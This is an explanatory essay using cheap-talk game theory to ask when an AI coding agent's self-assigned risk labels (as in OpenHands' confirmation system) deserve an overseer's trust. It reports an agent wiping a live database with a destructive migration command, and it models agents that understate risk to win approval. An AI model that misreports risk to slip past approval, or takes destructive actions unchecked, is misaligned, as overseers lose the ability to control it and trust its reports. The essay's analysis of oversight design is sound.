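# When an AI Agent's Warnings About Its Own Proposed Actions Can Be Believed

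## Background: an agent that reports on the risk of what it is about to do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands or edits to files, and carries them out through software tools. Many agents ask for permission before taking some actions. The agent often has more information about the action than whoever must approve it, so the request may include a short report of how dangerous the action is. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a listener should believe such reports from human speakers.

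A coding agent rebuilding part of a website may need to change the structure of the site's database, which programmers call a migration. It writes out the command, attaches a risk label and waits for a developer to read both and approve or block the command. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relayed the account of a developer who had skipped this step. The developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal project and required no manual confirmation. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command normally used to compare two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, the migration tool, makes the comparison in a scratch database that it wipes first, and the agent had given it the address of the live one. The command reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Backups and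 other copies saved most of the content.

Nothing in the wording of that command looks dangerous. The danger lay in where one address pointed, and the agent was better placed to know that than a developer skimming a prompt. Economists call a fact that one party knows and the other does not private information. (Here the agent had apparently mistaken the live database for a disposable one, so it had the means of knowing and still got it wrong. The basic theory assumes an agent that knows the risk.)

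### The OpenHands risk field

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, labels the risk of its own actions. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a security analyzer that rates each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a confirmation policy that uses the rating to decide whether the agent must wait for approval. Developers can replace either part without changing the other.

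With the default analyzer, the agent rates the risk of its own actions. According to OpenHands' documentation page *Security*, the software adds a required `security_risk` field to the form that the model fills in when it calls any tool that can change something. The model writes the command and the rating together. In the documentation's example, it gives `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, which deletes a folder, a rating of HIGH. The analyzer then copies the rating from the form without calling a model again. If the model leaves the field empty, the rating defaults to UNKNOWN, according to OpenHands' programming reference.

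LOW covers reading and searching. MEDIUM covers changes to user data, such as editing a file, and HIGH covers deletions, system commands and attempts to gain extra privileges. Under the default policy, ConfirmRisky, the agent pauses for a person to approve or reject any action rated HIGH or UNKNOWN, and runs LOW and MEDIUM actions immediately. Developers can lower the threshold or let UNKNOWN actions run without approval. After a rejection, the agent may try a safer action.

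A migration is hard to classify in this scheme. It changes user data, which suggests MEDIUM, and it may delete some, which suggests HIGH. An agent that thought `prisma migrate diff` only made a comparison might well write LOW. Under the default settings, the agent's choice between MEDIUM and HIGH determines whether any human sees the command before it runs. A human who does see it still relies partly on the agent's description. The sample program in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* prints the agent's own summary of the action first, if there is one, and then only the first hundred characters of the action itself, which could easily leave out a database address.

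OpenHands also supplies analyzers that do not take the agent's word.

| Analyzer | Where the rating comes from | Relies on the agent's label? |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSecurityAnalyzer (default) | The `security_risk` field | Yes |
| PatternSecurityAnalyzer | Text patterns for known threats, such as `rm -rf` | No |
| PolicyRailSecurityAnalyzer | Fixed rules for dangerous combinations, such as downloading code and executing it | No |
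| GraySwanAnalyzer | An outside service that receives the conversation history and the pending action | No |
| EnsembleSecurityAnalyzer | The highest rating among the analyzers it combines | Only if the default analyzer is among them |
| NoOpSecurityAnalyzer | None; every action is UNKNOWN | No |

According to one line of the guide, the default analyzer uses a separate model. The architecture page and the programming reference contradict this, and the guide's runnable samples create the analyzer without giving it a model.

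OpenHands's stated reason for the extra checkers is that an attacker can manipulate the model and disguise a dangerous command from it. In an ensemble, the highest risk rating applies, so a checker can raise the agent's LOW but cannot lower its HIGH. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that a checker that breaks down counts as HIGH. It also describes a different arrangement in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where a separate model session reviews the exact command planned whenever that command would otherwise need the user's approval. If the reviewer times out, the command is refused.

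Fixed rules, however, can miss commands whose danger depends on context. OpenHands lists threats such as mass deletion, raw disk writes and downloads piped into execution for its pattern and rule checkers, and `prisma migrate diff` resembles none of them. For such commands, the agent's own report may be the best information available, so it matters whether the report can be believed.

### What a message does to a belief

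In the economic literature, the sender is the informed party and the receiver is the party who decides. Here the sender is the agent, and the receiver is the overseer, the person or system that reads the report and decides what happens. A message is anything the agent sends that the overseer can read before deciding. A belief is the set of probabilities the overseer assigns to the possible states of affairs.

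Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief in the light of a message. The overseer multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance that the agent would have sent this message in that case, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that one migration in ten is dangerous, and that the agent writes HIGH on 80% of the dangerous ones and on 20% of the routine ones. Then

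P(dangerous | HIGH) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

The label raises the overseer's belief from 10% to 31%. A label of LOW brings it down to about 2.7%.

The label changes the overseer's belief in this calculation only because the 80% and 20% rates differ. If the agent wrote HIGH on half of the dangerous migrations and half of the routine ones, the belief would stay at 10%, however the manual defines HIGH. To learn anything from a label, the overseer needs some idea of how the agent assigns labels.

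### Risk, tolerance and bias

The risk, θ, is the probability that the proposed action does harm, and only the agent knows it. The overseer's tolerance, H, is the highest risk at which the overseer still prefers the action to go ahead. An overseer who gains 1 from a finished migration and loses 20 if it does harm breaks even at θ = 1/20, so H = 0.05. An overseer who is unsure of θ compares H with the average of θ under their current beliefs.

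The agent's tolerance, A, is the highest risk at which the agent wants an action approved. If A = H, the agent and an informed overseer want the same decision about every action. If A is larger than H, the agent wants approval for actions whose risk lies between H and A, but an informed overseer would refuse them.

When the response is a matter of degree, the bias, b, is the difference between the response the agent wants and the response the overseer wants at the same risk. If the overseer wants ten hours of testing for a migration and the agent wants seven, b is three hours. When the response is a yes or no, the gap between A and H measures their disagreement instead.

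### Equilibrium, and why babbling is always one

An equilibrium is a reporting rule for the agent and a response rule for the overseer, each of which is best given the other. The overseer's beliefs must also follow from the agent's rule by Bayesian updating.

Suppose routine migrations have θ = 0.01 and dangerous ones have θ = 0.30. As before, one in ten is dangerous. The agent can label each migration LOW or HIGH, and both parties have a tolerance of 0.05. In one equilibrium, the agent labels exactly the dangerous migrations HIGH, and the overseer blocks HIGH and approves LOW. The agent has no reason to mislabel a migration, because a false label would lead to a decision it dislikes.

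Now suppose the agent chooses its label by tossing a coin, and the overseer ignores the label and approves everything. The overseer cannot do better, because the label is unrelated to the risk and the average risk of 3.9% is below the tolerance of 5%. The agent cannot do better either, because no label changes what the overseer does. This is therefore also an equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. The same argument works for any tolerances and any number of labels, so a babbling equilibrium always exists, even between parties who want exactly the same thing.

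With the gains and losses above, a thousand migrations are worth 720 to the overseer under honest labels but only 220 under babbling, because the overseer then approves the hundred dangerous ones along with the rest.

### Cheap talk and its alternatives

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a better-informed sender will reveal to a receiver whose action determines the welfare of both, when the two want somewhat different actions. They concluded that the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and that under some further assumptions, reports are more informative when preferences are closer.

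Fourteen years later, *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argued that a speaker can have reason to tell the truth even when lying carries no direct penalty, because people act on what they are told and a misinformed listener may make a mistake that hurts the speaker too. The paper disagreed with economists who dismissed talk altogether because lying has no such penalty, and also with those who assumed that talk would bring people to an efficient outcome.

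Farrell and Rabin also argued that babbling, where the listener treats everything the speaker says as noise, is not always a sensible prediction when it is an equilibrium. In their example, a firm called Rayco must give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, and both want the job to fit her ability. Babbling is an equilibrium here, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. They admit that their case rests mostly on introspection, though they read the experiments of the time as broadly supportive. The argument applies fairly well to a risk label, whose meaning OpenHands sets out in the agent's instructions. But a shared language only ensures that the listener understands the words. In a second version of the example, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her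 ability, because it pays better, so Rayco understands her but learns nothing about her ability from what she says.

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. The default OpenHands risk label comes close to this. It takes no extra model call, it doesn't commit the agent to anything, and the confirmation policy can't test it. In one of the guide's sample tasks, the user asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark this harmless action as high risk to trigger the approval prompt. The label is not entirely unverifiable, though, because it comes attached to a command that a careful overseer can read.

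With a costly signal, by contrast, an informed party does something demanding that others in a different position would not find worth copying. Farrell and Rabin take the idea from the economist Michael Spence. For example, an able job applicant completes a degree that a less able one would find too burdensome. Similarly, an agent with a fixed number of interruptions per day would use one up with each warning, so it would have a reason to save them for serious risks.

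A third possibility is that the sender provides evidence, meaning that it can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of theory to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The log of a trial run on a copy of the database is evidence in this sense if the agent cannot edit it.

### Warnings and reassurances

A warning is a report that the proposed action is risky, and a reassurance is a report that it is safe. Silence also counts as a reassurance if the overseer takes it to mean the action is safe. An overseer may have good reason to believe an agent's warnings but not its reassurances, or the reverse.

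Suppose the agent understates risk to get its actions approved, and writes HIGH on only 30 of every 100 dangerous migrations and 9 of every 900 routine ones. After a warning, the probability that the migration is dangerous is 77%. After a reassurance it is 7%, barely below the initial 10%. If an overcautious agent instead writes HIGH on all the dangerous migrations and half of the routine ones, a warning raises the probability only to 18%, but a reassurance means the migration is certainly routine.

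The effect of leaving the risk field blank depends on the response rule. In OpenHands, UNKNOWN means "I don't know," and the default policy pauses on that rating, so an agent gains nothing by leaving the field blank. If a developer switches that setting off, a blank field has the same effect as a LOW rating. An ensemble of analyzers can have a similar effect, because by default it discards UNKNOWN ratings once any analyzer returns a definite one.

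Under the default policy, if the agent mistakenly reports HIGH, a person spends time reading and approving the command. If it mistakenly reports LOW or MEDIUM, the action runs before anyone has reviewed it, and the overseer learns of the error from the damage, if at all.

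## How far apart the agent's and the overseer's tolerance for risk may be

An overseer and an agent who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still communicate if the disagreement is small enough. That limit is easy to calculate when the overseer can only approve or block. If an action's risk is θ, and the overseer and agent tolerate risks up to H and A respectively, then approval is worth H − θ to the overseer and A − θ to the agent, and blocking is worth zero to both. (The earlier overseer, who stood to gain 1 or lose 20, fits this form with H = 0.05, because 1 − 20θ = 20(0.05 − θ).) The overseer knows both tolerances and how common each level of risk is, but not θ.

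### Why two labels are enough

Whether the agent writes a long report or rates the risk from one to ten, its report affects a yes-or-no decision only by changing the chance of approval. If θ is below A, the agent wants approval and sends whichever report makes it most likely. If θ is above A, it sends whichever report makes approval least likely. If θ equals A, it doesn't care which decision is made. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) uses this argument to show that any informative equilibrium with more than two messages has an equivalent with two, in which both parties get the same payoffs. An overseer with no other information therefore learns no more from a ten-point scale than from a pair of labels.

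The result does not depend on measuring risk with a single number. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for any finite list of possible situations and any preferences. If the receiver has two actions, then in the sender's best equilibrium either the sender recommends whichever action it prefers and the receiver complies, or the messages carry no information. With many situations and many actions, even approximating the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

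So the agent says "safe" when θ ≤ A and "risky" when θ > A, whatever the overseer's tolerance. An agent with A = 0.5 will call an action with a 45% chance of harm "safe", even if the overseer would never accept that risk.

### When the overseer should follow the report

An overseer who knows the rule takes "safe" to mean that θ is at most A. Approval makes sense if the average risk of such actions is no higher than H. Likewise, blocking after "risky" makes sense if the average risk of the actions above A is at least H. The overseer follows both labels only if

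E[θ | θ ≤ A] ≤ H ≤ E[θ | θ > A],

where E[θ | θ ≤ A] is the average risk among actions whose risk is at most A.

If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the two averages are A/2 and (1 + A)/2, and the condition becomes

2H − 1 ≤ A ≤ 2H.

A must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise the agent would give the same label to everything. (An agent that wants approval at any risk is the extreme case, and needs separate treatment.)

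Take an overseer with H = 0.3. The average risk is 0.5, so without a report this overseer blocks everything and gets zero. The lower limit on A is negative and can be ignored. The upper limit is 0.6. Below it, the overseer approves every action up to A and gains

∫₀ᴬ (H − θ) dθ = HA − A²/2.

| Agent's tolerance A | Average risk of actions labelled "safe" | Overseer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
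| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |

A small gap between the agent's and the overseer's tolerance reduces the overseer's gain only slightly. The gain also equals H²/2 − (A − H)²/2, so the loss grows with the square of the gap. An agent whose tolerance is a third higher than the overseer's reduces the possible gain by only a ninth, while one with twice the overseer's tolerance eliminates it.

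With A = 0.5, two-fifths of the actions the agent calls safe have a risk above 0.3. The overseer knows this but approves them anyway, because the label doesn't distinguish them from the other actions, which are good enough to make up for them. The agent therefore gets approval for some actions that a fully informed overseer would refuse, which Garfagnini and colleagues describe as persuasion.

### Bold agents' warnings and timid agents' reassurances

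Suppose the agent tolerates more risk than the overseer (A > H). It warns only about actions whose risk is above A, and therefore above H, so the overseer would have blocked every one of them with full information. This holds however the risks are distributed. The agent is more willing to act than the overseer and still advises against acting, which is about as good a reason to believe a warning as cheap talk can offer.

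The agent's reassurances are less reliable than its warnings, because it also labels actions "safe" when their risk is between the overseer's tolerance, H, and its own, A. If H = 0.3 and A = 0.7, the actions labelled "safe" have an average risk of 0.35. This is above H, so the overseer should block them.

If the agent is more timid than the overseer (A < H), the overseer can approve everything the agent calls safe, but the agent also warns about actions the overseer would accept. For example, if H = 0.8 and A = 0.5, the actions labelled "risky" have an average risk of 0.75, so the overseer approves them despite the warning. The overseer starts to heed the warnings only when A reaches 0.6, and even then they help very little at first. Approving everything gives this overseer 0.300, following an agent with A = 0.7 gives 0.315, and the maximum, at A = 0.8, is 0.320.

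Political scientists noticed something similar in human advisers. Building on a 1985 model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a policy would do. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) make a related argument about politicians in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* In their model, voters know less than the incumbent about the state of the world and cannot be sure of the incumbent's ideology. Under some conditions, a party gains more support by making proposals that are less typical of it, as when hawks take steps towards peace.

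Myers also holds that a neutral adviser could not provide the same information. That is only partly right in the approve-or-block model. A warning from a bolder agent does indicate a higher average risk. If risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a warning from an agent with A = 0.3 implies an average risk of 0.65, and one from an agent with A = 0.5 implies 0.75. But the bolder agent gives no warning of risks between 0.3 and 0.5, so an overseer with H = 0.3 is better off with the agent that shares this tolerance.

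A believable warning can also be useless. The overseer with H = 0.3 blocks the action whichever label an agent with A = 0.7 gives it. A bold agent's warnings help only an overseer who would otherwise have approved the action.

### When harm is rare

Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, and an overseer with no report would usually let it continue. In the model, this means the average risk of all actions is below H. The average risk of the actions below A can't be higher than the overall average, so the overseer can always act on a reassurance, however bold the agent is. The overseer can have reason to ignore a warning only if the agent is more timid than the overseer. If the overseer would block by default, it can always act on a warning, and it can have reason to ignore a reassurance only if the agent is bolder.

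Garfagnini and colleagues prove a result of this kind in a slightly different setting. A project is either good or bad, the agent has noisy evidence about which, and the agent receives an extra payoff if a good project goes ahead. If the decision-maker would reject the project without advice, the agent's advice becomes worthless once the extra payoff exceeds a certain size. If the decision-maker would accept the project without advice, no extra payoff is large enough to make the agent's advice worthless.

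The limit also loosens as the default gets closer to acceptance. Suppose the decision-maker gains as much from a good project as they lose from a bad one, so that H = 0.5. With the simplest kind of evidence in the paper, the formula allows the agent a tolerance of up to 0.69 if 90% of projects are bad, 0.75 if 75% are bad and 0.86 if 60% are bad. Once half the projects are good, the formula allows any finite bias.

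This assumes that the evidence is sometimes bad enough to make even a very bold agent want to stop. An agent whose warnings are perfectly credible may also hardly ever give one. To see how quickly warnings become rare, suppose the overseer tolerates a risk of up to 10%, and the share of actions with a risk above x is (1 − x)¹⁹. The average risk is then 5%, and about one action in seven exceeds the overseer's tolerance.

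| Agent's tolerance A | Warnings per 1,000 actions | Average risk after a warning | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 377 | 9.75% | None; the overseer ignores the warnings |
| 10% | 135 | 14.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 14 | 24% | 33% |
| 30% | 1 | 33.5% | 4% |

The gain here is relative to approving everything. An agent with a tolerance of 30% gives one excellent warning per thousand actions but lets through more than a hundred other actions that the overseer would have wanted to stop. An agent with a tolerance of 5% warns so often that it is sensible for the overseer to approve every action anyway. If that agent's tolerance rose to about 5.3%, the overseer should start taking its warnings seriously.

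The size of the gap between H and A matters less than the number of actions whose risk falls between them. In the earlier example, every migration had a risk of either 1% or 30%, and the overseer's tolerance was 5%. An agent with a tolerance of 25% would still label every migration as the overseer would like.

### What asking adds

When the overseer follows both labels, an action goes ahead exactly when θ ≤ A. The same would happen if the agent never asked, so the approval prompt adds only a click and a delay. Garfagnini and colleagues state the general result that, when an uninformed decision-maker has two options, informative cheap talk leads to the same outcome as delegation. The comparison comes out differently with graded responses.

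If the agent tolerates far more risk than the overseer, the overseer does better to ask the agent than to let it decide. With H = 0.3 and A = 0.8, the overseer loses 0.08 on average by letting the agent decide, but can get zero by keeping the decision and blocking everything.

It also helps if the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. A developer may recognise the database address in a command, or remember that a colleague is about to give a demonstration. Garfagnini and colleagues analyse this case by giving the decision-maker an independent signal. In a set of numbers that fits their worked example, good and bad projects are equally common. The decision-maker gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one, while the agent gains 1.8 or loses 1. Each sees a separate signal between 0 and 1, which is more likely to be high if the project is good.

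In equilibrium the agent recommends any project for which its own signal is at least 1/4. The decision-maker accepts a recommended project if their signal is at least 3/8, and accepts a project the agent advised against only if it is at least 7/8. So in three-eighths of cases the decision-maker rejects regardless of the advice, in one-eighth they accept regardless, and in the remaining half they do what the agent recommends. Working out the results of this and three other arrangements gives:

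| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 87% | 41% | 0.230 |
| The decision-maker decides alone | 75% | 25% | 0.250 |
| Both must vote yes, with no report | 81% | 23% | 0.287 |
| The agent recommends, the decision-maker decides | 82% | 23% | 0.297 |

The agent is less careful when somebody else is checking. Deciding alone, it would accept a project if its signal was above 0.36. When it only recommends, it lowers this standard to 0.25, because its recommendation makes a difference only when the decision-maker's own signal is between 3/8 and 7/8, and signals in that range are on balance good news about the project. When both must vote yes, the agent's vote matters only if the decision-maker has also voted yes, which is even better news, so the agent's standard drops to 0.19.

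An informed overseer can also use more than two labels. A middle label may reassure an overseer whose own impression is fairly good, but not one who already has doubts. Garfagnini and colleagues show that, with the kind of evidence in this example, an equilibrium with three messages always exists, and that these richer reports can leave the decision-maker better off than handing over the uncertain cases. In OpenHands, a MEDIUM label could therefore help a developer who reads the commands and has lowered the threshold so that MEDIUM actions wait for approval.

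### The Oversight Game

So far the agent has always asked, but in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) asking is a choice. At each step, a fixed pretrained system proposes an action. The agent then chooses "play", which means going ahead, or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop an agent that plays, even by choosing to oversee.

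Overman and Bayati give conditions under which an agent that chooses more autonomy for its own benefit will leave the human no worse off. They assume the game is a Markov potential game, which means that both players share a function, Φ, such that whenever one player alone changes its policy, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's payoff is then Φ plus a remainder that the player's own policy cannot affect. They also make an "ask-burden" assumption, under which the human's remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

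Their main theorem has a short proof. Suppose the agent switches from "ask" to "play" in one situation and is no worse off. The switch doesn't change the agent's remainder, so Φ cannot have fallen. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the human's remainder, and under the ask-burden assumption the human's remainder cannot fall. So the human is no worse off either.

The potential function is a much stronger requirement than it may seem. Here is a single approve-or-block decision in this format, with overseeing taken to mean blocking and the agent's payoff written first:

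| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | A − θ, H − θ | A − θ, H − θ |
| Agent asks | A − θ, H − θ | 0, 0 |

If the agent plays, the human's choice doesn't affect the human's payoff, so Φ must be the same across the top row. If the human trusts, the agent's choice doesn't affect the agent's payoff, so Φ must be the same down the left column. Three of the four cells therefore have the same Φ. Moving from the bottom-left cell to the bottom-right lowers the human's payoff by H − θ, so Φ must fall by H − θ. Moving from the top-right cell to the bottom-right lowers the agent's payoff by A − θ, so Φ must also fall by A − θ. Both can be true only if A = H. Subtracting a fixed amount from the human's payoff for each question doesn't change this, since the human loses that amount whether they trust or oversee.

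In a one-off decision, then, an exact potential function rules out any difference in tolerance. Overman and Bayati discuss a version in which shutdown is the human's only remedy and the two players' rewards can differ. But their proof assumes the potential function, and also that the human values the proposed action at least as much as the agent does (H ≥ A in the notation used here). With H ≥ A the theorem is hardly needed, because an agent that prefers acting to being blocked must face a risk below A, and therefore below H. The worrying case is the bold agent, for which A > H. If H = 0.3, A = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, the agent gains 0.1 by acting instead of being blocked, and the human loses 0.1.

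Overman and Bayati would reply that the conditions are meant as a specification for designers, who can satisfy them by giving both players the same reward. That works, but the theorem then reduces to the observation that two players with identical payoffs gain and lose together. The difficult part is getting a real agent to pursue the reward the designer wrote down.

They also prove weaker guarantees for players who differ slightly. If the two players' expected payoffs never differ by more than δ, an agent that gains more than 2δ by playing also benefits the human. For H = 0.3 and A = 0.5, δ is 0.2, and the guarantee covers only actions with a risk below 0.1. In another result, each player's reward at every step can differ from a shared reward by up to κ. The human then loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent chooses autonomy, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present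 one. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 400κ, which is a weak guarantee over a long task.

Their experiments show that two players with the same reward can learn to coordinate. In a small grid world, a system trained without lava went straight through three patches of it when they were added. Both players lost 50 points for each unsafe move and 0.1 each time the agent asked or the "human" oversaw. After training separately, they avoided all the lava and intervened on 28.2% of steps, even though the human could only substitute a random safe move.

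A second experiment used 144 tool-use tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without being told what to buy. Language models played both the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the human player oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. They coordinated well, but their shared reward had already removed the conflict between them. In another grid-world test, the penalties for asking and overseeing differed between the players, who still learned to avoid the lava. That test doesn't show what would happen if the agent gave less weight to the harm than the human did.

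### When the overseer ignores the question

The Oversight Game also leaves out the agent's private knowledge. A follow-up, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), gives the agent information about the action that the human lacks, and finds that communication can fail even when both want the same outcome.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, but its sensors show a bracket is about to give way. The operator on the floor cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the operator expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed. The operator would intervene only if the chance of a hazard were above 34%.

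If the operator doesn't treat a question from the robot as evidence of danger, the question won't change that 30%. Asking would only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop it at once. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 per decision on average, even with a 50% chance that the operator would want the retrieval done anyway. The same numbers apply to Tong's software example, in which a coding agent finds that its proposed change to a login system will expose a hidden bug, and its supervisor is a chief executive who cannot read the code.

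The robot and the operator have the same payoffs, so they meet the tolerance condition and an informative equilibrium exists. They don't reach it because the operator treats the question as noise, as in a babbling equilibrium. Tong suggests designing the interface so that people understand what a question means, or keeping questions rare enough to be informative. Without either change, the operator may still learn from experience, since their estimate of the chance of a hazard will rise above 34% after enough stacks topple.

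## Why risk reports shrink to a few coarse labels

An overseer who can only approve or block an action needs only two labels, but many overseers have more options. A developer can test a migration for an hour or for three days, or let the agent run it with fewer privileges, so an exact risk figure would be useful. Crawford and Sobel's model shows why an agent that wants even slightly less caution than its overseer does can't credibly give an exact figure.

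### Why exact figures fail

Suppose the overseer wants 25θ hours of testing for a migration with risk θ, from none for a harmless migration to 25 hours for one sure to end in disaster. The agent always wants three hours less. Measured as a share of 25 hours, the overseer's ideal response is θ and the agent's is θ − b, where b = 0.12. If the actual response is y, the overseer loses (y − θ)² and the agent loses (y − θ + b)². The overseer knows b but not θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

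If the overseer believed the reported figures, an agent whose migration had a risk of 0.40 would report 0.28 and get seven hours of testing instead of ten. An overseer who knew this would add 0.12 to every figure. The agent would then report 0.16, the overseer would have to add 0.24, and so on.

Broad labels prevent the agent from slightly understating a risk to reduce testing. If the form offers only LOW and HIGH, the agent can't cut just three hours of testing. It can only switch from HIGH to LOW, which brings far less testing, and for a very dangerous migration even the agent would want more than that.

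### How wide the ranges must be

Suppose, then, that the agent reports only which interval, or cell, the risk falls in. The overseer's best response to a label is the average risk in that cell, which is its midpoint. Take two neighbouring cells, one from s to t and the other from t to u. An agent whose risk is exactly t must be indifferent between the two labels, because otherwise agents with a risk just to one side of t would switch. This agent wants the response t − b, so t − b must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

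t − b = ½ [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t − s = (u − t) + 4b.

Each cell is therefore 4b wider than the next one up. (Textbooks usually give the sender a preference for a larger response, so their cells widen upwards. This agent wants less testing, so the widest cell is at the low-risk end.)

Let ℓ₁ be the length of the narrowest cell, at the top of the scale. With N cells, the lengths are ℓ₁, ℓ₁ + 4b, ℓ₁ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1. Hence Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or

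ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

This length has to be positive, so N labels can work only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). The largest possible N is therefore the largest whole number below ½(1 + √(1 + 2/b)).

Two labels are possible only if b is below 1/4, which is a disagreement between the agent and the overseer of less than six and a quarter hours on the 25-hour scale. Three labels require b below 1/12, or about two hours and five minutes. Ten require b below 1/180, or about eight minutes.

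Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculated the partitions for several biases as a yardstick for language models, which mostly didn't report in cells at all. Here are their results, turned round for an agent that wants less testing:

| Bias b | Disagreement | Most labels possible | Cuts between labels | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
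| 0.01 | 15 minutes | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 1 hour | 4 | 0.49, 0.82, 0.99 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 2 hours | 3 | 0.65, 0.99 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 3 hours | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 |

With no information, the overseer would order 12.5 hours of testing for every proposed action and lose 0.083 on average. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias. Partitions with fewer cells are also equilibria, including babbling, which has only one cell.

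Sobel and Crawford's result about partitions also covers other distributions of risk and other preferences. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.) The exact limits on b, however, depend on all risks being equally likely. With the earlier distribution for rare harm, where the average risk is 5%, two labels can work for any b below 0.475. But at b = 0.12 the agent would write HIGH only when the risk is above about 0.32, which happens in six of every 10,000 migrations, and the labels would remove less than 3% of the loss from having no report.

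### What a LOW label means

When b = 0.12, LOW means that the risk is between 0 and 0.74. The overseer responds to the average, 0.37, with 9.25 hours of testing. HIGH means that the risk is above 0.74, and the overseer responds with 21.75 hours. A migration with a 70% chance of doing harm is therefore labeled LOW and gets about half the testing the overseer would want for it. A migration with a 2% chance also gets 9.25 hours, when half an hour would be enough.

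An overseer who understands how the agent uses LOW won't be deceived by it, but one who gives the word its ordinary meaning will test far too little. With b = 0.08, the labels are even further from their ordinary meanings. LOW covers risks up to 0.65 and MEDIUM covers those from 0.65 to 0.99, so the average migration labelled MEDIUM has an 82% chance of doing harm. The agent uses HIGH only for the top 1.3% of risks. Adding this third label reduces the loss only slightly, from 0.027 in the best two-label equilibrium at this bias to 0.026.

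Coarse reports hurt the agent too. Hasani Balyani and colleagues show that its average loss is the overseer's plus b², or 0.050 when b = 0.12. If the overseer learned the exact risk, the agent would lose only b², or 0.014. Both would prefer exact reports, but once the agent knows the risk of a particular migration, it would rather understate it.

For the same reason, an overseer in this model does better to let the agent choose the hours than to ask it for labels. The agent would always test for three hours too few, but the overseer's loss would be 0.014, compared with 0.035 using labels. Delegating is better at every bias small enough for two labels to work. In the approve-or-block case, however, asking and delegating led to the same decisions whenever the overseer followed the labels.

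### Why more levels don't help

Suppose a developer finds LOW too broad when b = 0.08 and adds a VERY LOW level for its bottom half, up to a risk of 0.33. An overseer who believed the new label would run about four hours of testing for VERY LOW and about twelve for LOW. An agent with a risk of 0.35 wants just under seven hours, which is closer to four than to twelve, so it reports VERY LOW, as does every agent with a risk up to 0.41. Once the overseer notices and runs more testing for VERY LOW, the cutoffs shift again.

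The agent and the overseer can't settle with four labels in use. With b = 0.08 and N = 4, the formula for ℓ₁ gives −0.23, and a cell can't have a negative length. The agent would either leave one label unused or use two interchangeably, and the overseer would learn no more than from three labels. To get a fourth useful label, the developer would have to bring the bias below 1/24, a disagreement of about an hour.

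### Coarse labels without a conflict

A form with three levels forces even an agent with no bias to be coarse. The best it can do is divide the range into equal thirds, which costs the overseer 0.009. In general, the loss with N labels is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The part without b is the loss from having only N labels, and the rest is the loss from the unequal cells that a bias produces. At b = 0.08 with three labels, these are 0.009 and 0.017, so most of the loss comes from the bias. An unbiased agent could make good use of more labels, and ten would reduce the loss to less than 0.001.

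Limited bandwidth can also reduce reports to a few coarse labels, even when both parties want the same thing, because they have too few messages to share what they know. In the extreme case, the agent can communicate only by asking or not asking.

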